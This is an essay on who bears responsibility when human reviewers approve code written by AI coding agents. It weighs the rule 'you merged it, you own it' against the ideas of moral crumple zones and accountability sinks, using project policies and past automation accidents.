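# Code reviewers as moral crumple zones and accountability sinks for agent-written software

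## What a merge approval is and what kinds of responsibility it can carry

In code review, someone checks a change to a program before it takes effect. Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, trace the practice to the formal, in-person inspections of the 1970s. Teams have since moved the work online, where a reviewer reads the proposed change alone and replies in writing. A satisfied reviewer records an approval, which allows the change to be merged, meaning added to the code everyone on the project shares.

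For most of this history, one person wrote a change and another checked it. Coding agents now do much of the writing. These are AI systems that carry out a software task over many steps, such as editing files, running tests and proposing the result as a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the shared code. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, more than 40% of the pull requests of September 2026 began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests in one month, and the share in March had been 17%. The true share may be higher because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The share also doesn't measure how many lines of code agents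 write. That figure is available for Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells. Claude writes roughly 90% of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

A person usually still has to approve what the agent wrote. Many programmers apply the rule "you merged it, you own it" to that person, meaning that whoever approves or merges a change answers for it as if they had written it.

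### From a task to a release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct the delivery address on an order until the parcel leaves the warehouse. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) divide this kind of job into nine events, from assigning the task to releasing the finished software. With Copilot, GitHub's agent, these events go roughly as follows.

The tasking developer is the person who describes the new feature in ordinary English and gives the description to the agent. On GitHub, only people with write access (permission to change the project's code) can give the agent work. The agent may draw up a plan first. Copilot's users can read the plan, but the agent does not wait for them to do so. Farrag and Saber found that Claude Code and a rival tool, Cursor, each offer a mode in which the agent stops until a person accepts the plan.

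The agent then works on a branch, a separate version of the code where its edits cannot affect the running shop. It adds a page with a form, the code that saves the new address, and a few tests. It saves its edits in commits, which are sets of changes labelled with their authors' names. GitHub lists Copilot as the author and the developer who assigned the task as co-author. By default, Copilot also scans its work for security flaws, passwords left in the code and outside components with known weaknesses, and has GitHub's AI reviewer check it before completing the pull request.

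A pull request shows the reviewer a description of the change and a "diff", which lists every line removed or added, file by file. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests alter more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

The automated tests come next. These are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. When Copilot proposes a change on GitHub, the tests do not start until a person clicks a button marked "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says to inspect the change first, because the system that runs the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can remove this step with a setting announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Clicking the button only permits testing and does not approve the change for merging. Tests catch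 only the problems somebody thought to test for. The shop's tests check that a customer can change the address on an order, and they pass, but none of them tries to open an order that belongs to somebody else.

Today a reviewer reads the diff, asks questions, requests corrections, and approves the change or declines to. AI tools increasingly take part in the reading. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Most AI review tools only advise. Anthropic built its own reviewer to comment on pull requests and leave approval to people, which *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes as "still a human call", and GitHub does not let Copilot approve or merge pull requests.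 But at least one company, Cursor, offers a product that can approve low-risk changes without a person, once the customer has set the criteria and the highest risk level allowed.

The reviewer or the developer who tasked the agent may then merge the change, since approving and merging are separate acts. A change can also be merged without approval. GitHub requires approvals only if a project's administrators have turned that requirement on, and Farrag and Saber infer from GitHub's instructions that it is off by default.

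The last step is release, or deployment, when the company copies the new version onto the machines that serve its customers. Some projects name people who must sign off on the release, while others release automatically after the merge. Until then, a mistake only means some rework for the team. But the agent's page never checks that an order belongs to the person viewing it, so once the page is released, a customer of the shop can change the order number in the web address and see a stranger's name and home address.

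### The tasking developer and the second reviewer

"You merged it, you own it" can apply to either of two people, and they stand in quite different positions.

The person who merges a change may be the developer who gave the agent its task and looked at the result. This developer chose to use an agent, wrote the instructions and knows what the feature is for. If the result is unsatisfactory, the developer can send it back to the agent, or discard it and write the code by hand. On a project that requires no approvals, no one else has to look at the change before it goes live.

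The other is a colleague who is asked to approve the merge. The colleague did not choose the tool or write the instructions, and may first learn about the feature from the diff. When developers wrote the code themselves, a reviewer could ask the author why a line was there, and the author would normally know. A developer who assigns the task to an agent may have read its work closely or barely at all, and the colleague can't tell which from the diff. Each of them could easily assume that the other had read the code carefully.

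GitHub's rules distinguish between these two people. Where a project requires approvals, the tasking developer's approval of Copilot's pull request does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve before anyone can merge. According to GitHub's documentation, this is meant to keep the approval requirement working as project owners expect. In effect, GitHub treats the tasking developer as an author, who cannot independently check their own work. Expecting the tasking developer to answer for the code "as if they had written it" is therefore a fairly small step, but expecting the same of the colleague is a much larger one that needs a separate argument.

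The distinction is easy to miss because descriptions of code review have traditionally included two roles. Dorner and colleagues sort reviews into four combinations, by whether a person or a language model writes the code and whether a person or a language model checks it. The developer who merges their own agent's work and the colleague who approves it both count as a person reviewing a model's code. The scheme has no separate place for the person who set the task.

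### Five things "responsible" can mean

When the shop's customers learn that strangers can read their addresses, someone will ask who is responsible. "Responsible" can describe at least five different relations between a person and a failure.

| Kind | What it means | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the outcome by acting or failing to act | The agent left out the check on who owns the order, and a developer merged the page without it |
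| Role duties | What a job requires of the person who holds it | The shop expects its reviewers to examine every page that displays customer data |
| Answerability | The duty to explain and justify what one did | The head of engineering asks the reviewer why they approved the page, and the reviewer has to reply |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for what one did | The reviewer noticed the missing check and approved anyway, to meet a deadline |
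| Liability | The legal duty to pay for or otherwise repair harm | A court orders the shop to compensate the customers |

One kind of responsibility often exists without the others. The agent is a cause of the leak, but it has no job duties and no court can hold it liable. A company can be liable when none of its staff deserves blame. A reviewer can owe an explanation and give one that clears them of blame, such as "the page relied on a check in another file, which a colleague removed the same morning". Role duties, unlike the other kinds, bind the reviewer before anything has gone wrong.

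"Own" in the ownership rule can have any of these meanings except, perhaps, the purely causal one. A manager who tells a developer "you own it" may mean that the developer must get up at night to repair the page, must be able to explain it, or will take the blame if it fails. Someone can consistently accept the first two demands and reject the third. Much of the dispute over the rule arises because some people defend it in one sense while others attack it in another.

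Blaming someone takes more justification than expecting them to explain what they did. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently and that doing so would have affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew of the risk or was at fault for not knowing (culpable ignorance).

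Both conditions come in degrees. A reviewer who approved the shop's address page without opening it did not know about the flaw, but that ignorance is culpable because they could have looked and it was their job to. A reviewer who read every line is harder to judge. The flaw is a missing check, which no line of the diff shows, so the reviewer had to notice that something was absent. Whether they should have noticed depends on what a competent reviewer would have caught in the time available. Control also varies. A reviewer's formal power to withhold approval looks like complete control over whether the page ships, but it amounts to little if a manager routinely overrides refusals.

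The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines, nobody meets these conditions. In Farrag and Saber's summary, a responsibility gap opens when the operator cannot fully predict what a system will do, so the grounds for holding a person responsible fail, and the machine cannot bear the responsibility either. Coding agents are hard to predict too, but a reviewer does not have to predict the text of a change, because the agent has already written it and it takes effect only after someone accepts it. The reviewer can inspect it instead, which gives the ownership rule a better starting point than it would have for the supervisor of a self-driving car, provided that inspection can find the faults.

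The standard account of answerability comes from the study of government. Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a test for whether an official is accountable. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body entitled to an account. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The judgement can be favourable, and the consequences can be as informal as a damaged reputation, but Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is merely supplying information. Answerability, as the table uses the term, is the first part of this relationship, the giving of reasons.

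When this definition is applied to a merge, the reviewer is the actor, and the forum might be a team lead, a meeting that examines the failure, a customer or a court. Each would ask for something different. A company that stores every approval but never asks anyone about them has no forum and so, on Bovens's terms, no accountability. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where publishing information helps those who want to hold officials to account but does not by itself subject anyone to scrutiny. An approval records that the reviewer accepted the change, but not what they understood of it, so a forum that wants an account has to get it from the reviewer.

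### Three positions on the ownership rule

Two terms from outside software have shaped the debate about reviewers' responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person with limited control who bears the blame when an automated system fails. The writer Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for a procedure that leaves no one answerable for a decision, although other writers use it for a person an organisation has put in place to take the blame.

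The rule "you merged it, you own it" may put responsibility where it belongs, or it may mainly absorb blame that belongs to the design of the tools and of the work around them. On one view, the approver rightly owns the change because they had the power to stop it and chose to let it through. On a second, the approver is a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for failures they had no realistic way of preventing. On a third, approval is an accountability sink, because everyone can point to a completed procedure and nobody has to answer for the decision. The second and third views are both criticisms of the rule, but they lead to different predictions about a failure like the shop's. The person who clicked "approve" will be blamed if reviewers are crumple zones, whereas nobody will be if approval is a sink.

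## The case that whoever merges the code should own it

Many programmers who defend the ownership rule use coding agents every day. Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, has written that every line remains his responsibility. Simon Willison, co-creator of the framework Django, will not commit code he could not explain to somebody else. Mitchell Hashimoto holds contributors to Ghostty, his terminal program, to a similar standard. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces the project's policy, which allows AI help if contributors disclose it and "fully understand all code". Under the policy, anyone who needs an AI tool to explain a change should not submit it.

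The engineer Addy Osmani (2026) sets out the position at greater length in *Own the Outer Loop*. He describes an inner loop in which an agent investigates a task, writes the code and tests it until the checks pass. An engineer outside that loop looks at the evidence, such as test results and logs, and decides whether to ship the change, block it or send it back. "The model may write the line, but the Verdict is mine," Osmani writes. The engineer must also be able to explain that decision to anyone who asks.

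In an earlier essay, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani lists what a developer who opens a pull request should give the reviewer: the purpose of the change, proof that it works, its level of risk and the AI's part in it, and one or two places where the reviewer's judgement would help most. In Osmani's view, a developer who can't supply these doesn't understand the change well enough to ask anyone to approve it. So the developer who tasked the agent has to take ownership before the reviewer opens the diff.

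These programmers set different standards. Hashimoto requires contributors to understand everything. Osmani wants someone to be able to explain "exactly what changed", but concedes that "the agent can ship more than you can review" and suggests that engineers read samples of the output. An engineer who reads samples can explain why they trusted the agent's tests, but not what the unread parts contain. Peter Steinberger, a developer whom Osmani quotes, says of his own projects, "most code I don't read".

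*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analysed the writings of four early adopters, Steinberger, Ronacher, Willison and Hashimoto. In 2025, the human still made all the decisions about what to build and what to accept, and remained accountable. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed a wider group in 2026, agents were doing much more of the work, but people were still accountable. The four were chosen partly for their reputations, and the survey was exploratory, so the study mainly shows that skilled users accept the rule for themselves. Steinberger can accept the risk of unread code on his own project, but that doesn't settle whether a company may place that risk on a colleague who approves the code.

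### Five arguments for the rule

The reasons that these programmers and the developers of Linux give can be arranged as five arguments. They support different kinds of responsibility.

| Premises | Conclusion | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must explain a change and face the consequences if it fails. An agent cannot face consequences. | A person must answer for the change. | Answerability |
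| Whoever could have stopped a harmful change shares responsibility for letting it through. The person who merges holds the last veto. | The person who merges shares responsibility for the harm. | Blameworthiness, if they also knew or should have known of the risk |
| Whoever gains from delegating work should carry the risk of it. People who hand work to agents gain time and output. | They should bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. | Liability, or a duty to repair |
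| Approving what one knows one has not checked is a fault. Ignorance that comes from one's own fault does not excuse. | A reviewer who approves unread code cannot plead ignorance of its flaws. | Blameworthiness |
| People check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. A clear rule tells one person in advance to expect it. | Naming an owner lets fewer faults through. | Role duties |

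An agent can produce a fluent explanation of its code, so the claim that only a person can answer for it depends on who can face consequences. Osmani writes that agents can merge code within a policy but "cannot inherit the consequences". Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that consequences be possible. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, used similar reasoning in May 2026 to decide who counts as a reviewer. Kozlowski, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, argued that tools cannot make statements or take responsibility for a review, and proposed that a reviewer must be "a person with known identity". Corbet (2026), in *Re*, accepted the change to the kernel's documentation. But this argument only shows that some person has to answer, and that person could be the head of engineering or the tasking developer instead of whoever merges the code.

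The veto argument identifies a specific person, the one who merges the change. The agent can finish its work without a merge, so the decision to merge affects what happens next. However, the person who merges may not have the last veto, since some projects require another sign-off before release. A veto is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which changes to stop. In the online shop, the colleague could have blocked the address page at any time before the merge, but had no reason to unless they noticed that the page never checked who owned an order.

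Osmani's version of the argument from gain is that "leverage creates obligations". The shop's developer who assigned the task got a finished feature without writing it, and the company got it sooner, while the colleague who reviewed it got more work. So the argument supports ownership by the developer, perhaps even more by the company, and hardly at all by the colleague. Reviewers seem to agree. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that their willingness to review AI-written pull requests depended on whether the contributor had tested the change, would answer questions and would maintain the code after the merge. Otherwise, the reviewer has to do the contributor's work too. The respondents were describing their own criteria, so the survey is better evidence of what reviewers consider fair than of how they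 behave when busy.

The argument from ignorance has an advantage over the others because it does not depend on whether the reviewer could have found the flaw. The fault is approving something unread, which the reviewer does control. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply the same principle to contributors, who must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. But the argument applies only to people who know they haven't checked. A colleague who read the shop's whole diff carefully and still didn't notice the missing check has not committed this fault.

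Naming an owner can be worthwhile even if nobody deserves blame. If a rule names either the developer who assigned the task or the colleague who reviews the code in advance, that person can no longer leave the close reading to the other. Experiments on accountability can test whether the named person then checks the code any better. The choice of owner also matters, because someone who already knows the feature has more to check the code against than someone who first sees the feature in the diff.

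All five arguments apply to a developer who tasks an agent and merges the result. They apply less strongly to a colleague who only reviews the code. The colleague is a person, holds a veto and may know they skimmed, but they gained little from the delegation and had no part in the work. That is enough to ask them for an honest account of their review, but not to make them answer for the code as if they had written it.

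### What projects put in their policies

The Linux kernel project has had to turn the principle into rules because thousands of developers send it changes, called patches. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, as it stood in November 2026, a human, not an AI agent, must add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs. The human who submits the patch must also review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

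A sign-off on a Linux kernel patch covers less than one might expect. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, the person signing off certifies that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. Maintainers, the developers in charge of each part of the kernel, add their own sign-offs as they forward the patch, which records the route it took. A reviewer can add a "Reviewed-by" line, which states that they carried out a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the patch out, but expressly does not guarantee that the code will work.

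Under the Linux kernel's rules, the submitter therefore bears full responsibility. The nearest counterpart in a company is the developer who gave the agent the task. The reviewer vouches only for having done a review and for the opinion they formed, so "you merged it, you own it" would make reviewers responsible for more than the kernel's rules do.

The kernel's developers have kept this clause while giving up on a related one, which asks contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. The Linux kernel documentation still included that request in September. Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, had proposed dropping it in July, arguing that many people ignored the tag and nobody had a clear use for the information. Pinchart (2026), in *Re*, replied that the kernel's other guidelines still ask for disclosure and that the page ought to mention this. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds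 Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the next version of Linux carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, joined the discussion to reject restrictions on AI tools. He thinks developers need to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use.

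The section on the tag had disappeared by November. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, and contributors are supposed to explain this in the message that introduces it, according to the news site LWN, as quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). *Corporate Linux* objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether an AI model introduced them. The ownership rule still works in that case, because the submitter answers for the patch either way. Reviewers may be worse off, though. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of a patch a tool generated, and a maintainer can apply it only if the contributor is candid.

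Most popular projects have no written policy on AI contributions. Hora and Robbes searched 1,000 of the most popular repositories (project archives) on GitHub and found such policies in 118. Of these, 78% allowed AI help and 74% required a human in the loop. The 88 projects that required a human are less than 9% of those searched.

A later, larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), classified 281 policies from 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. Two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or understanding the code, but only 43.4% explicitly made the human contributor accountable. Projects are still working out what they want. Half of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked had changed since their creation, in some cases to enforce human accountability.

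These figures are sometimes a poor guide to who owns a merge, because "human in the loop" usually refers to the contributor. Keras, a machine-learning library, places ultimate responsibility entirely on the human author. The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python software, come closer to the ownership rule by taking responsibility for what "we merge and release", though contributors remain responsible for the code they publish. The maintainers chose this rule themselves and can reject any contribution they don't want to answer for. An employee whose manager expects an approval by the end of the day may not have that freedom, depending on the consequences of refusing.

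### The engineer's seal

Engineers have had a similar rule for much longer. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer seals and signs the plans for a bridge or a large building, and is then accountable for them and can lose their licence over them. But an engineer may only seal work that was under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean that the engineer was involved from conception to completion, and either made the engineering decisions or supervised the people who did. Reviewing finished drawings does not qualify if the engineer took no part in the design. The society's code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

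This prohibition helps make it fair to hold engineers responsible for the plans they seal. They had the chance to shape those plans, and nobody may ask them to sign a stranger's drawings.

Software projects have adopted the engineers' duty to answer for what they sign, but only part of the prohibition on signing work they didn't direct. Ghostty and the Linux kernel forbid people to submit code they don't understand, which does limit what a developer may sign. But a developer can understand finished code without having directed how it was made. A tasking developer who wrote careful instructions, corrected the agent's plan and chose the tests might meet the engineers' standard, while one who typed a sentence and merged the result an hour later would not.

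The colleague who reviews the pull request usually can't satisfy that requirement, because they come in after the agent has finished. Checking finished work is normal. Engineering firms also use independent checkers, but a checker doesn't take over the design engineer's responsibility by reviewing the drawings. If software followed the same practice, the developer who gave the agent the task would sign for the change, and the colleague would be responsible for the quality of the check.

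The seal also gives an engineer's refusal some force. Building authorities will not accept certain plans without a seal, so an engineer who refuses to sign can hold up the job. Programmers rarely have a licence that would give their refusal similar force. The American body that sets engineers' licensing exams introduced an exam for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. If a reviewer at the online shop declines to approve the address page, a manager can ask another reviewer.

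### When skimming is normal

The argument from culpable ignorance is weaker if hardly anyone reads agent-written code in full. Suppose the shop's agents open thirty pull requests a day, reviewers have ten minutes for each one, and everyone, including the head of engineering, knows that reviewers skim. A competent reviewer would skim too. It then seems unfair to single out the reviewer who happened to approve the leak, when the others also skimmed and were lucky.

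A defender of the rule can reply that a common practice may still be negligent. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods supporting them had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether that connection would hold. The engineers argued that designing such connections was customarily the fabricator's job. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences anyway, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

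The hotel's engineers could have done the calculation, but the shop's reviewers can't read thirty pull requests properly in five hours. A duty to do so would require the impossible. The defender must therefore also argue that the reviewer didn't have to approve all thirty. They could have read six and left the rest waiting, or approved with a note such as "I checked the form but not the code that loads the order". Either way, the shop would have known what had been checked. An approval without a note lets others believe that someone has checked the whole change.

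I think this reply succeeds against a reviewer who keeps quiet about skimming and could have spoken up without much trouble.

The case that whoever merges the code should own it is weaker where everyone at the company already knows that an approval means a quick look. The approval then misleads nobody inside the company, and the managers who rely on it have accepted the same risk. The case is also weaker where a reviewer who leaves pull requests waiting would be marked down for it at the next appraisal.

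Even a reviewer with no such excuse may deserve less blame than the ownership rule assigns. They might have read the shop's whole diff and still not noticed the missing check. If so, they are at fault for approving a page they had not read, but reading it would not have kept the customers' addresses private.

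## The case that reviewers take blame for failures they could not prevent

The shop records who approved the address page, so when customers find out that strangers can see their addresses, the reviewer's name is easy to look up. The record looks the same whether the reviewer skimmed the diff or read all of it and didn't notice a missing check that no line would reveal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

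Elish considers a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat, because nobody has to plan it. The operator can end up with the blame because of how engineers divided the work between person and machine, how regulators certify the machine, or how journalists report the accident in its first few days.

### Three accidents

In March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while clearing a clogged pipe. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a pressure-relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators could still switch pumps on and off, but no gauge showed them directly how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they concluded that the system had too much water. They switched off the emergency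 pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated it described systemic problems at the plant and recommended more attention to how people interact with the controls. But it also said the equipment was "sufficiently good" that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish points out that the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks and that the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

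Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly without the usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel that the other was steering the opposite way. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, set the warning off again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

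French investigators listed several causes, including the cockpit's feedback to the pilots and the pilots' training, but American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. Elish traces part of the blame to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so an accident caused by the handover itself can only count as the pilot's failure. American aviation also has an ownership rule, a federal regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft.

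In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to monitor the car and brake in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The modified Volvo's own automatic brakes would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Federal investigators described the software failures two months later.

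Vasquez had been watching television on her phone, according to the federal investigation cited in Riess and Sottile's *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that a court could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

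Elish writes that the actions of the staff at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse, and she accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. But she argues that these operators were blamed out of proportion to the control they had, while designers, managers and regulators with as much control or more received little blame. A reviewer who made a real mistake can therefore still be a moral crumple zone.

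She also gives a case in which the operators largely escaped blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered a dose but reported that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Technicians could learn of the problem only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, before anyone has had time to investigate. Software flaws often come to light slowly. If the shop's engineers trace the leak before it becomes public, the reviewer has a better chance of a fair hearing than Vasquez had.

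### Three marks of a moral crumple zone

The three accidents Elish describes share features that could form a checklist, though she does not offer one herself. The operators had limited control over the outcome, blame concentrated on the people nearest to the failure, and the technology's reputation survived.

The claim about reputation needs a narrow reading. After Three Mile Island, American utilities finished many reactors they had already ordered but ordered no new ones until about 2008. Uber took its test cars off Arizona's roads and sold its self-driving business in 2020. Neither technology kept the public's full trust. For a time, though, each accident was still explained as a failure by the person rather than the machine. The equivalent in code review would be a company that corrects the reviewer and sees no reason to change the agent.

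| Mark | Sign that a reviewer is in a moral crumple zone | Sign that the mark is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited control | Most competent reviewers would miss the flaw in the time available, or managers override refusals | Most would catch it, and refusing costs them little |
| Concentrated blame | The inquiry stops once it has the reviewer's name | The inquiry also examines the tasking developer, the managers who set the pace and the maker of the agent |
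| Surviving reputation | The company disciplines the reviewer and leaves the agent as it was | The company changes the agent's instructions, tests or permissions |

Reviewers complain about limited control. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, keeps hearing from people who must take responsibility for the code of colleagues who are "uncritically hitting enter". But Cate, who has managed engineers, wonders how much of this is grumpiness, and suggests that "AI slop" has become a new way to say "I didn't like it". A company can't tell from complaints whether a reviewer could have caught a particular flaw. It would need to know how other reviewers do with the same code.

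Some developers have little control because they gave it up. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) adopted "I will not read a line of this code" as a starting constraint for his own work, while admitting that it isn't safe to stop reading. He relies on tests, guardrails and monitoring instead. If one of his programs fails, he can't complain that someone else denied him control over it.

Concentrated blame is easier to find, at least in anecdotes. An engineer quoted in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* had used Claude Code to write features that crashed his company's product twice. His boss told him he would be fired if it happened again. The engineer concedes that it is "easy to just blow it off" when it comes to checking the code, especially when everyone at the company is trying to work ten times faster. He was the tasking developer and chose how closely to look, so he had more control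 than a colleague asked only for an approval. But only he was threatened, although the pressure for speed was shared. The blame would not count as concentrated if the company had also examined who set that pace.

The pattern is older than coding agents. In *The Reverse Centaur* (2026), a software engineer describes often seeing bosses hire one person to answer for the poor work of a group of cheap offshore developers, and fears that programmers will now do the same job for a chatbot. Because offshore developers could at least explain their code or lose the contract, the person in the office is likely to take even more of the blame for an agent's work.

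Amazon's website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon attributed the one incident involving AI tools to an engineer's action, not to faulty AI-written code. That explanation protects the technology's reputation, but it may also be correct. It would count as a sign of a moral crumple zone only if Amazon had then left the tools and the process around them unchanged.

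In a smaller failure, by contrast, the technology did not come out looking faultless, because an AI coding tool's developer treated its error as a defect in the tool. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, discusses the case. The tool was moving a block of code from one file to another and changed the word "break" to "continue", which sent the program into an endless loop. A reader's comment under the post describes two remedies. One was to hold the person at the keyboard responsible. The other, which the developer chose, was to let the AI copy and paste text as a person would, so that it was less likely to make such slips. The comment calls both remedies fair, and they are compatible.

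### Doctorow's reverse centaur

Elish allows that a moral crumple zone can form by accident. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow makes the harsher accusation that taking the blame can be the person's job.

*Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (Doctorow, 2025) borrows two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer who produced most of a 64-page summer supplement for the publisher Hearst, including a list of recommended books, many of which a chatbot had made up. A journalist who had once worked on similar lists recalled a team of three interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Hearst's writer had to do the work of dozens of people, so he could not have checked it properly. Doctorow concludes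 that he was "paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes" and calls him an "accountability sink", although Davies uses the term for procedures.

The workload is good evidence that the writer could not do the job well, but much weaker evidence of why Hearst arranged the work that way. Doctorow concedes that he doesn't know whether anyone told the writer to use AI. An employer who wants cheap copy and gives no thought to errors would produce the same supplement as one who wants somebody to blame for them. Hearst's motive may not matter much to whether blaming the writer was fair, since the writer was equally unable to check the lists in either case.

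The difference between a centaur and a reverse centaur is who decides how to use the tool. Doctorow was a centaur when he had an AI model transcribe thirty hours of podcasts to find a quotation, which he then checked against the recording. Programmers such as Willison and Hashimoto, who defend the ownership rule, are also centaurs, because they choose their tools and decide how much agent-written code to accept. A reviewer who must approve thirty pull requests a day is a reverse centaur. The ownership rule could therefore be fair to the programmers who recommend it but unfair to many who have to follow it.

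In *AI software assistants make the hardest kinds of bugs to spot* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow argues that programmers who review AI-written code are worse off than anyone else who checks an AI's work, for two reasons. First, people who watch a mostly reliable machine stop noticing its rare errors, which he calls automation blindness. He compares them with airport screeners, who find water bottles all day but miss the weapons that testers smuggle through. Second, a language model produces the most plausible next piece of text, so its mistakes look like correct code. Suppose all but one of the libraries (packages of ready-made code) for reading documents follow the same naming pattern. A model may produce the regular name for the exception, and an attacker who has published a malicious library under that name gets it into the program.

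That example is from August 2025 and shows only part of today's problem. If nobody has published a library under the invented name, the program fails as soon as the agent runs it, and agents now routinely run their code and fix what fails. This supports Doctorow's argument in a different way, because the mistakes that still reach the reviewer are mainly ones that tests don't reveal. There are fewer of them than before, but they are harder to find. The shop's page worked for a customer who looked up their own order, so the tests passed and the agent found nothing to correct.

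He also doubts that programmers can still refuse. In *Bragging about replacing coders with AI is a sales-pitch* (2025), he recalls that a programmer who quit in the morning could once have a better job by evening. Now programmers have to worry about layoffs. Another post, *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers*, applies his theory that companies try abusive technologies on people with little power before using them on everyone else. His own evidence for the change is mixed, since he says that technology companies had mostly cut back on hiring marketers, administrators and personnel staff, not programmers. A weak job market also does not show that managers punish reviewers for saying no, which depends on the company.

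### How far a reviewer resembles a pilot

The Air France pilots had less than five minutes in a falling aircraft. A reviewer can usually take hours over a pull request, read all of it, run it, and ask the agent or the tasking developer what a line is for. The pilots were also already in an emergency, whereas if the shop's reviewer does nothing, the new page stays off the website and customers keep using the old one. Some changes, such as urgent security fixes, are exceptions, but most features can wait a day.

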